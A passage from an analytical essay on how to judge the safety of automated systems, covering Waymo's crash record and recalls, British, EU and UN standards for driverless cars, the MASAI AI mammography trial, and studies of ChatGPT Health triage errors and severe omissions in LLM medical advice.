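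Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the *New York Times* in December 2025 that Waymo's results called for urgency on public health grounds. He compared them to clinical trials that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the other patients. This is a good reason to expand a service with such a large benefit. But doctors who find that a drug harms one group of patients stop giving it to that group, even if it helps everyone else. Waymo also keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

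The known failures pose a small risk compared with the crashes avoided. The two school districts' lists and the two freeway recalls cover 49 incidents. If each had carried a 5% chance of a serious crash, we would expect two or three such crashes, compared with the 55 that Waymo's cars avoided. The list is incomplete because most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA is investigating came later, but even several times as many incidents would cause far fewer serious crashes than the cars avoided. However, a crash into a road crew or a group of children could kill several people and would still count as only one serious crash.

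### Koopman's objections

Koopman's main concern is what a company should do once it knows its cars are breaking a safety rule. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He suggests Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the buses' online tracking to avoid them. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, and he proposes a points system that would have a similar effect on driverless cars.

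A reader replied to his article that driverless cars may be worth accepting if they are much safer overall and worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument against banning the cars but a weaker one against Austin's request, because Waymo could have stopped driving for a few hours a day and kept most of the benefit.

Pausing during those hours would have led to more crashes, and Waymo's figures allow an estimate of how many. In all their driving in Austin, its cars had about 3.6 fewer serious crashes and 58 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had. If a fifth of that driving took place while school buses were running, handing that fifth over to average drivers would have led to about 0.7 more serious crashes and 12 more injury crashes. A pause of a few months would have added only part of that. Whether the pause was justified depends on how likely the cars were to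 hit a child, which Waymo was in the best position to estimate. According to the filing, its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses when it considered the recall. That comparison can show whether the cars were worse than people, but not whether a short pause would have prevented more harm than it caused.

He also asks how anyone can trust a company's claim that it has fixed a fault. In his early 2026 article, he counted two failed attempts to correct how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and asked what other hazards the company might have missed. By November, its cars had driven into floods and had entered closed freeway lanes both before and after a recall. These events support his doubts about Waymo's testing, but they don't show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. The crash figures are strong evidence that the cars are not more dangerous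 on city streets.

Koopman suspects that the recurring faults all stem from "end-to-end" machine learning, in which a system learns to drive from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting, such as a stop sign on the side of a bus. In Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he gives a gap between two cones as another example. Waymo's filings neither confirm nor rule out his explanation. In its school bus filing, Waymo attributes the problem to a change in how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, which could cause trouble in either kind of system.

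Such mistakes are more dangerous at freeway speeds. A car that makes one at 15 mph can usually brake in time, but at 60 mph it needs much more room and may reach a road crew before a remote assistant can reply. Waymo's good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, even if the software makes the same number of mistakes on both.

California's order deals with this difference by removing the cars from the roads that Waymo's comparison doesn't cover and leaving them on the streets where their advantage is well established. The drawback is that passengers may drive themselves on the freeway instead, or spend longer in a taxi on ordinary streets.

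The DMV will reconsider once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That ability is far easier to test than a death rate. By the rule of three, 300 closures without a car wrongly entering one would put the failure rate below 1% per closure, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. Seven cars at the same closure would count as little more than one trial, and each significant change to the software would restart the count. Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake if a car heads for the cones.

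## Driving laws that reject the average driver as the standard

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives on the same streets, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a stricter standard by requiring the government to aim for driverless cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

The two standards can differ widely, because a few drivers cause much of the harm. Suppose drunk, drugged, exhausted and distracted drivers do 5% of all driving and cause 40% of deaths and serious injuries. Everyone else does 95% of the driving and causes 60% of the harm, so their rate of harm per mile is 0.60/0.95, or 63% of the average. A driverless car that matched this second group would be 37% safer than the average driver. A car that was only 10% safer than average would be over 40% more dangerous than the second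 group.

The average-human rule relies on an assumption about whose driving the car will replace. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver would reduce harm by 10% on a random sample of journeys. But if it replaced only sober and attentive drivers, it would increase harm on their journeys by over 40%.

### The options before the Law Commissions

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles. Their joint report of January 2022 describes a consultation on three possible safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault crash, or safer overall than the average driver.

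Everyone agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on the standard for comparison. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver without at-fault crashes. The other 38 suggested variations or different tests. Because these were people and organisations that chose to reply, a lead of two responses is very weak evidence of wider opinion.

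Those who favoured the average driver as the standard worried that a higher one would cause delay. The developer Five AI thought a high initial standard would be impossible to meet and prove before deployment. The motor manufacturers' trade body warned of "needless casualties" during the delay, much as RAND had. Those who favoured the careful driver as the standard thought the public would expect more than average driving, and the insurer Direct Line feared that crashes would put people off the technology.

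The few respondents who preferred the standard of a driver without at-fault crashes thought it would be easier to quantify. But careless drivers can go for years without causing a crash, so a clean record doesn't show that someone drives well. Some respondents found all three options too lenient. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road, and Transport for London wanted cars that were safer than a careful driver and kept improving.

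The commissions also raised the question of blame. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. The average for human drivers includes crashes caused by drunk drivers, which society treats as crimes. If driverless cars only had to match that average, regulators would have to accept some equally bad crashes as a normal part of the service.

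This is a weak argument about harm, because a death is just as bad whether or not a person would have gone to prison for it. It is a stronger argument about incentives. Reckless drivers know they may be punished, while a company whose cars stayed within the permitted average might face no consequences for a crash it could easily have prevented.

The commissions left the choice to ministers because they saw how much risk to accept as a political question. They recommended a published standard that officials could measure and that included a comparison with the harm drivers cause in Great Britain. The country matters because some American states and EU countries have death rates more than four times as high. The type of service also matters. The commissions noted that a driverless bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than cars.

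### What Parliament chose

The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a "statement of safety principles" aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Courts already knew the phrase "careful and competent", which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely.

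A fleet could achieve one aim and not the other. Driverless taxis might each drive as well as a careful person, yet total injuries could rise if cheap fares attracted passengers from buses. The requirement for safer roads overall covers this case, which a comparison between drivers would miss.

The Act also treats traffic infractions separately from crashes. Before authorising a vehicle, the Secretary of State must be satisfied that it can travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction. After that, a single infraction allows the Secretary of State to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. A company with Waymo's crash record could therefore still lose its authorisation because its vehicles drove into closed lanes.

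Each authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government could permit a car on city streets but not on motorways. California's regulator made that distinction only after Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones.

### How officials would recognise careful driving

The government published a draft of the principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act allows. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CMS expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the government can authorise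 any vehicle.

The draft has ten principles, most of which describe how a vehicle should behave, but no numerical target. For example, a driverless car should obey temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks, adapt to the weather and respond safely to the emergency services. Waymo recalled its cars over failures in all three areas.

To make such behaviour testable, two government agencies have adapted the assessment framework that British driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Two countries could therefore both require "careful and competent" driving but disagree on whether the same car meets that standard.

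The Department for Transport gives several reasons for not setting a number. Britain has no large driverless fleet, and trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates vary by road type, and some police forces have had problems recording crashes. Crash figures also come too late to inform the initial decision to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to require statistical proof before authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set a target later. The Law Commissions expected a measurable standard to be most useful once the cars were on the road, when a regulator could use it to reassure the public after a crash or to suspend a fleet that fell short. Under the Act, the government must assess the cars' performance every year, but the draft doesn't define a failing result. Ministers could add a numerical target once British data exist. A revised statement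 takes effect 40 days after they present it to Parliament, unless either House objects.

Because the standard sets no number, it relies on inferring safety from behaviour. The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. Examiners make the same inference about learner drivers, but it is less reliable for software, as it was with BP's exam.

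The draft's tenth principle, on fitting the vehicle to the territory where it will drive, comes closest to setting a measurable benchmark. If a company uses data on human drivers to show its car is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

As with Waymo's benchmark, a regulator who left out some drivers' crashes would also have to leave out their miles. In the example at the start of this section, removing the excluded drivers' 40% of the harm but not their 5% of the miles would put careful drivers at 60% of the average rate instead of 63%, which is a small error. The error could be larger if distracted drivers were also excluded, because distraction is more common than drunkenness. If the excluded drivers did 30% of the driving and caused 60% of the harm, the same mistake would give 40% instead of 57%, making the standard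 much stricter than intended.

### German, European and UN rules

In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". British respondents who wanted automated cars to be safer than the average driver used almost the same phrase. The commission's standard compares automated driving with human driving as a whole, and it doesn't specify a margin of improvement or a unit of exposure, such as miles driven.

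A balance of this kind can improve while one group becomes less safe. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. If driverless cars halved these casualties among car occupants but raised them by 5% among the other three groups, the total would still fall by about 130, or 3.5%.

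The Law Commissions expected the British standard to ensure that no existing group of road users faced greater risk than before. The draft principles are slightly weaker, because manufacturers need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in any group's risk, which could allow a small one. The Department for Transport's companion document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence and shows support for this kind of protection. Of the 59 respondents that answered a question about including a principle of equality and fairness, 85% were in favour.

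The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, includes an indicative rate of deaths per hour of operation. An hourly rate favours slow vehicles. At the American death rate that RAND used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, traffic averaging 25 mph has one death in about 3.7 million hours. Traffic averaging 60 mph has one in about 1.5 million hours, though it is no more dangerous per mile. An hourly limit therefore makes sense only for comparing similar vehicles on similar roads. A single death rate also can't show whether pedestrians are worse off, because it doesn't separate deaths by type of victim.

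The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", according to the British consultation document. Britain expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, but the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would do so within about a month.

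Under the regulation, a manufacturer must undergo audits of its safety management, show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep reporting on the system's performance after deployment (summarized in UN News, 2026). A serious danger to cyclists could count as an unreasonable risk even if the cars were safer overall, depending on how the approving authority interpreted the phrase.

| Approach | Comparator | Unit of exposure | Can an average hide a group made worse off? |
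|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Act and draft principles | Careful and competent drivers | None | Less easily, because of the principle on groups |
| German ethics commission | Human driving as a whole | None | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Similar existing transport | Hour of operation | Yes, if judged by the death rate alone |
| UN Regulation 185 | Competent and careful driver | None in the general requirement | Possibly, depending on what counts as unreasonable |

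### How safe people want the cars to be

Many people say they want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Most people find it hard to judge very small probabilities, so these exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that people want safer cars.

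*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examines why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars, using three studies with 4,566 participants in total. It attributes these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. If a driver thinks her own risk is half the average, a car that is 40% safer than average will seem 20% more dangerous to her than driving herself.

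She may be right. Most drivers can easily be safer than the average, though not the median, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the average risk. In the earlier example, sober, attentive drivers as a group have a risk 37% below average. Some of them would be taking a greater risk in a car that only just beat the average, so their reluctance isn't simply overconfidence.

The British government commissioned newer research for the draft principles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three for drivers and three for non-drivers. Surveys before and after the workshops asked whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles. Most participants supported it, though many found the phrase vague. Most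 rejected the average driver as too low a standard. The sample was not representative of the country, and the researchers didn't intend it to be.

The participants disagreed about how demanding the benchmark was. Most drivers thought that the majority of British motorists were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Some participants in Stirling wanted cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers.

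Support grew in the workshops after the researchers showed a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, as a "golden standard". Their report recommends defining careful and competent driving as the standard of only the very best drivers. The government's draft principles describe a more ordinary driver, who is sober, attentive and law-abiding. The workshops are therefore good evidence of support for a standard above the average, but weaker evidence of support for the government's proposed standard.

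### Whether public demands justify a stricter law

A driver who trusts her own skill more than a machine's can keep driving, so the law can respect her preference without banning driverless cars. Other people have less choice. A taxi passenger chooses the ride but has no control over how the software drives, and a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. As the Law Commissions noted, people are less willing to accept risks that are new or imposed on them.

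But pedestrians don't choose the human drivers around them either. If a driverless car replaces a more dangerous driver, the risk to pedestrians falls. A law that demanded cars a hundred times safer would leave pedestrians among the more dangerous drivers for longer. Pedestrians' lack of choice is a good reason to make sure that they are no worse off, and perhaps that they get a fair share of the benefit, but it doesn't justify requiring cars to be any particular number of times safer.

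Public opinion also matters because cars that people refuse to use can't prevent many crashes. According to a report by the consultancy DG Cities, cited in the consultation document, a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. But a stricter standard may not be the only way to earn trust. Workshop participants distrusted information from manufacturers and had more confidence in independent certification, which a government could require whatever safety standard it set.

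The department objects to a higher standard mainly because it would cause delay. Nobody has agreed on what "better than careful and competent" means, and companies would have to meet British requirements on top of the UN's. How much this matters depends on how good the available cars are. A fleet with Waymo's record on city streets would probably pass a much stricter test, so the threshold itself would delay it very little, though proving that it had passed could take longer. A company with less safe cars would have to wait, but that might be right if those cars were more dangerous than the drivers they replaced.

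The careful driver is also a poor standard for some tasks. Respondents to the call for evidence said that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a driver to notice a hazard and react. At 30 mph, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. If software could react in half a second, the car would travel about 7 metres before braking. A car with the slower response could meet the human standard and still hit a child it could have avoided with the faster one. Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for insurers, proposed using as the standard a competent person driving a car with the most advanced driver assistance available. This would partly solve the problem, and the standard would rise as the technology improved.

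For tasks that nearly everyone performs well, such as staying out of a closed lane, the careful driver and the average driver are almost the same standard. Testing each of these tasks separately matters more than which standard is used, because it prevents good driving elsewhere from making up for failing at one of them.

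## Medical AI that is accurate overall and wrong in emergencies

Kahn's hypothetical AI finds more abnormalities than doctors but misses more of the most aggressive cancers. A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), has since tested something close to it. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. The AI group also later had slightly fewer of the cancers that screening fails to find, including fewer aggressive ones. The difference in aggressive cancers could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that AI missed more of them.

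A test published in February 2026 examined ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. The chatbot usually gave good advice on moderately urgent cases, but in about half of its answers to emergencies it said the patient could wait. Other researchers dispute how much of that failure came from the chatbot and how much from the test.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

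This change cut the number of readings by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That is close to the 45% expected if a tenth of mammograms score 10, since radiologists would then do 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in the *Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures. They then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

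| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers that were larger or more advanced (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of faster-growing types (other than "luminal A") | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
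| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The protocol allowed interval cancers to increase by up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI procedure therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

The evidence on aggressive cancers is weaker still, because there were so few. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from 51% fewer to 8% more for the faster-growing types, and from 48% fewer to 21% more for the larger or more advanced tumours. Women in the trial who had AI-supported screening were less likely to develop aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years, as the medical news site ecancer reported, but another trial could find otherwise. Researchers would need about 330,000 women, three times as many as MASAI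 had, for an 80% chance of confirming a 27% reduction in the faster-growing types.

### Why interval cancers matter

Interval cancers tend to grow faster than the cancers that screening finds, but they are so rare that they would hardly affect an average error rate. False alarms are far more common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. If another system cut false alarms from 1.5% to 1.3% of women but doubled the rate of interval cancers, its average error rate would still fall, from 1.68% to 1.65%.

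Counting the cancers found at screening isn't enough either. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer earlier can still help the patient, and according to the position paper, most of the extra ones were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But they account for most of the increase in sensitivity. If AI had found them and left the interval cancer rate at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

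Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of what radiologists miss, because many of them leave no trace on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, and the radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of the cases. If the same share applies in Sweden, MASAI's upper limit of 18% more interval cancers rules out a doubling of the cancers that a radiologist could have caught, but it allows an increase of up to 58%.

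### AI with radiologists and AI alone

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that the software could do the job alone. The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives an idea of how it would perform alone. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If the software had cleared everyone with a lower score, it would have missed about one in eight of those cancers.

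The software gave a 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's procedure, one radiologist instead of two would have read the scans for the other 55%, so these are the patients the procedure could harm. The trial's results suggest that the software's help to radiologists at least made up for the lost reading, but that might not be true everywhere. AJMC (2026) notes that the trial took place only in Sweden, covered a single round of screening, and might have gone differently with less experienced radiologists.

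A more cautious arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the software as a third reader, which can raise an alarm but never replaces a person. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one study of this arrangement, in which the three readers did better than the usual two. The arrangement doesn't save radiologists' time, which matters in countries that don't have enough of them.

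### ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, tested whether it would tell people to go to hospital when they needed to. They published the results in *Nature Medicine*, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises them.

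The researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios covering 21 specialties. Three doctors decided how urgent each one was, on a scale of four levels:

- A: watch the symptoms at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to an emergency department now.

Each scenario had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had obstacles to care, such as no insurance. This produced 960 answers.

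The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency. But it recommended too much care in 65% of answers to non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of answers to emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

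An operator that tracked only average accuracy might never notice a failure like this, because few users have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and ten of them need an emergency department. If the chatbot advises 95% of the others correctly but only 48% of those ten, its overall accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 95% if it handled emergencies as well as everything else.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to refer users at high risk of suicide to an American crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that the referral appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described how they intended to hurt themselves.

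A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help find such mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave 112 psychiatric scenarios to each of 15 chatbots and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as high for 95.6% of all answers, including all 23 that recommended too little care for an emergency. A clinic that had a person check only the low-confidence answers would have caught none of the 23.

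### How much of the failure came from the test

The strongest criticism of the Mount Sinai study concerns its 52% figure. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced it to 33 of 64 answers, all to versions of four scenarios. These were the only scenarios for which the study accepted only the emergency department as a correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In each pair, one scenario included test results and the other gave only symptoms.

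Of the 33 wrong answers, 28 were about asthma. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma cases and 16% of the diabetic ones, so the 52% is an average of two very different results. It also leaves out strokes and severe allergic reactions, which Mount Sinai says the chatbot handled well. Sixty-four answers about two illnesses aren't enough to estimate how often a chatbot fails in emergencies generally, just as asking an AI one question a hundred times doesn't produce a hundred independent trials.

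Fraile Navarro and colleagues also objected to the exam-like prompt, which told the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. To see how much this mattered, they gave one version of each of the 60 scenarios to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats. Some formats kept the study's original wording, and others used a rewrite in a patient's own words. The models answered with either a letter or ordinary prose. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the prose answers to letters.

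| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 scenarios | Too little care, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while the error rate in emergencies tripled from the best format to the worst. But the errors in prose were milder than the 50% rate might imply. In every one, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which counted as level C. Many answers also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a home blood test was high or the patient couldn't do one. A patient could reply with the result, but the evaluation ended after one message.

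The answers treated as correct are also open to dispute. A doctor who checked a sample of the prose answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. The same doctor disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately. This was one doctor's opinion against a consensus of three.

These criticisms don't account for all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the asthma scenario included test results, the six other models recommended the emergency department every time they were given the original prompt, but ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent level in 13 of 16 versions. The format can't explain that difference, because the prompt was the same. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the standard versions of the four scenarios, where it made only one mistake. But that comparison makes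 it look more accurate than it was, because the standard version of the asthma scenario with symptoms alone was the only one of 16 that it got right.

The study is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health gave worse advice than other models about one kind of asthma attack, but only weak evidence that it misses half of all emergencies. The study also can't show whether people are better off without the chatbot, because the researchers compared its answers with an agreed standard rather than with what patients would do without it. Those patients may wait even longer, or may phone a nurse who also makes mistakes.

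### Hidden stratification

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used the term "hidden stratification" for good overall accuracy that conceals failure in an important subgroup.

One of their examples was a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured the probability that it would rate a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall. But doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a patient who already had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on those patients and 0.77 on patients without a drain. It was worse at finding untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital would want it to find.

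The triage scenarios show a similar gap. When the six models answered in prose, they were correct on 84.7% of the scenarios that included test results and 72.6% of those with symptoms alone. Someone who has test results has often seen a doctor already, while a person deciding at home whether to go to hospital may have only symptoms. Part of the gap may come from how the scenarios were made, though. The Mount Sinai researchers created the symptom-only scenarios by deleting the test results and keeping the same correct answers, some of which may no longer be right.

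A model's average can also improve while a subgroup stays where it was. A newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. A hospital that upgraded because of the first figure would get no more warning of the cancers that screening misses. (A top score isn't the same as finding the cancer, either. When Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an earlier AI system on the mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, they also had radiologists check that it had marked the right place.)

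The remedy is to decide in advance which groups matter and report results for each one. The MASAI researchers did this for age and breast density, and sensitivity was higher with AI across both. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). AI did not improve sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and are usually less urgent. The researchers didn't record ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the software worked less well for some ethnic groups. Reporting by group can't reveal problems in groups that nobody thought to record, and some recorded groups may be too small to judge.

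### Severe errors in medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured severe errors directly. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers listed the things a doctor might do in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 options. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every option on a scale from 1 to 9.

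A rating of 9 means that failing to recommend the option could do severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that recommending it could. Ratings closer to the middle mean moderate or mild harm, and options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Another AI model then compares each answer with the list, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

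In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion, but more slowly and with drugs to prevent a reaction.

In the latest version of the study, from mid-2026, systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing for any patient would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. AMBOSS, a medical information company, says its system had the lowest rate. That system searches medical references before answering, and tools of this kind did better than general-purpose models.

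The best result has improved considerably since the first version, from December 2025, in which the best model made severe errors in about 9% of cases. That rate isn't directly comparable with the current one, because the researchers changed the cases and the scoring, and the severe error rate for doing nothing rose from 29% to 37%. As a share of the rate for doing nothing, the best system's rate fell from about 30% to 8%.

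The comparison with doing nothing also depends on whether we count the cases with severe errors or the errors themselves. In the first version, no model made severe errors in more than 22.2% of cases, so every model beat doing nothing by that count. But the weakest models often made several severe errors in the same case, for a total of about 40 per 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing.

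### What the models leave out

More than 80% of the severe errors in the latest version are omissions, such as not recommending an important test. These are harder for a doctor to catch. A doctor may notice a dangerous drug on a list, but has to know the case well to notice that a test is missing. Doctors who rely too much on the advice are even less likely to notice.

The true share may be lower. The grading is strict and treats advice as missing if an answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would also leave out of a short reply. But *IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that omissions did more harm on average than bad advice in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2's average harm scores were 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice. Claude Opus did the main scoring and was also one of the models tested,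 so its own scores deserve some caution.

### Whether the models do less severe harm than doctors

The best models in NOHARM did better than doctors on a measure that gives severe errors extra weight. In the first version, ten internal medicine specialists answered 30 of the cases using the internet and medical references but no AI. The best of 31 models scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors on avoiding harm, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. Ten doctors is a small group, and picking the best model after the test somewhat overstates its advantage. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that an AI with a better average must do worse on severe errors, though a hospital that chose one of the weakest models would have done more harm.

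The latest version has a larger comparison, a randomised study of 101 doctors. Each answered six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the answers by combining precision $P$ (how much of the advice was appropriate) with recall $R$ (how much of the appropriate advice the answer included):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In both parts, a severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one and three times as much as a moderate one. Doctors' scores improved significantly when they had AI.

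Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because adjusting them slightly hardly changed the ranking of models. That stability doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. If a severe error causes a death and a mild one causes a few days of nausea, 24 is far too low, and a system could score better than a doctor while making more fatal mistakes. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow minor failures a million times as often as catastrophic ones. Comparing severe errors alone would avoid the need for weights.

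The doctors in the randomised study also left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 alone. The doctors lost much of the benefit by ignoring the model's advice, whereas the worry for BP was that engineers would follow an AI too readily. The doctors and the model made different enough mistakes that each could correct the other's, which is the best argument for using them together.

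Combining models also helped when a strong model made the final check. A model that reviewed another model's answer scored 2.6 points higher than one that reviewed its own, which would make sense if models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

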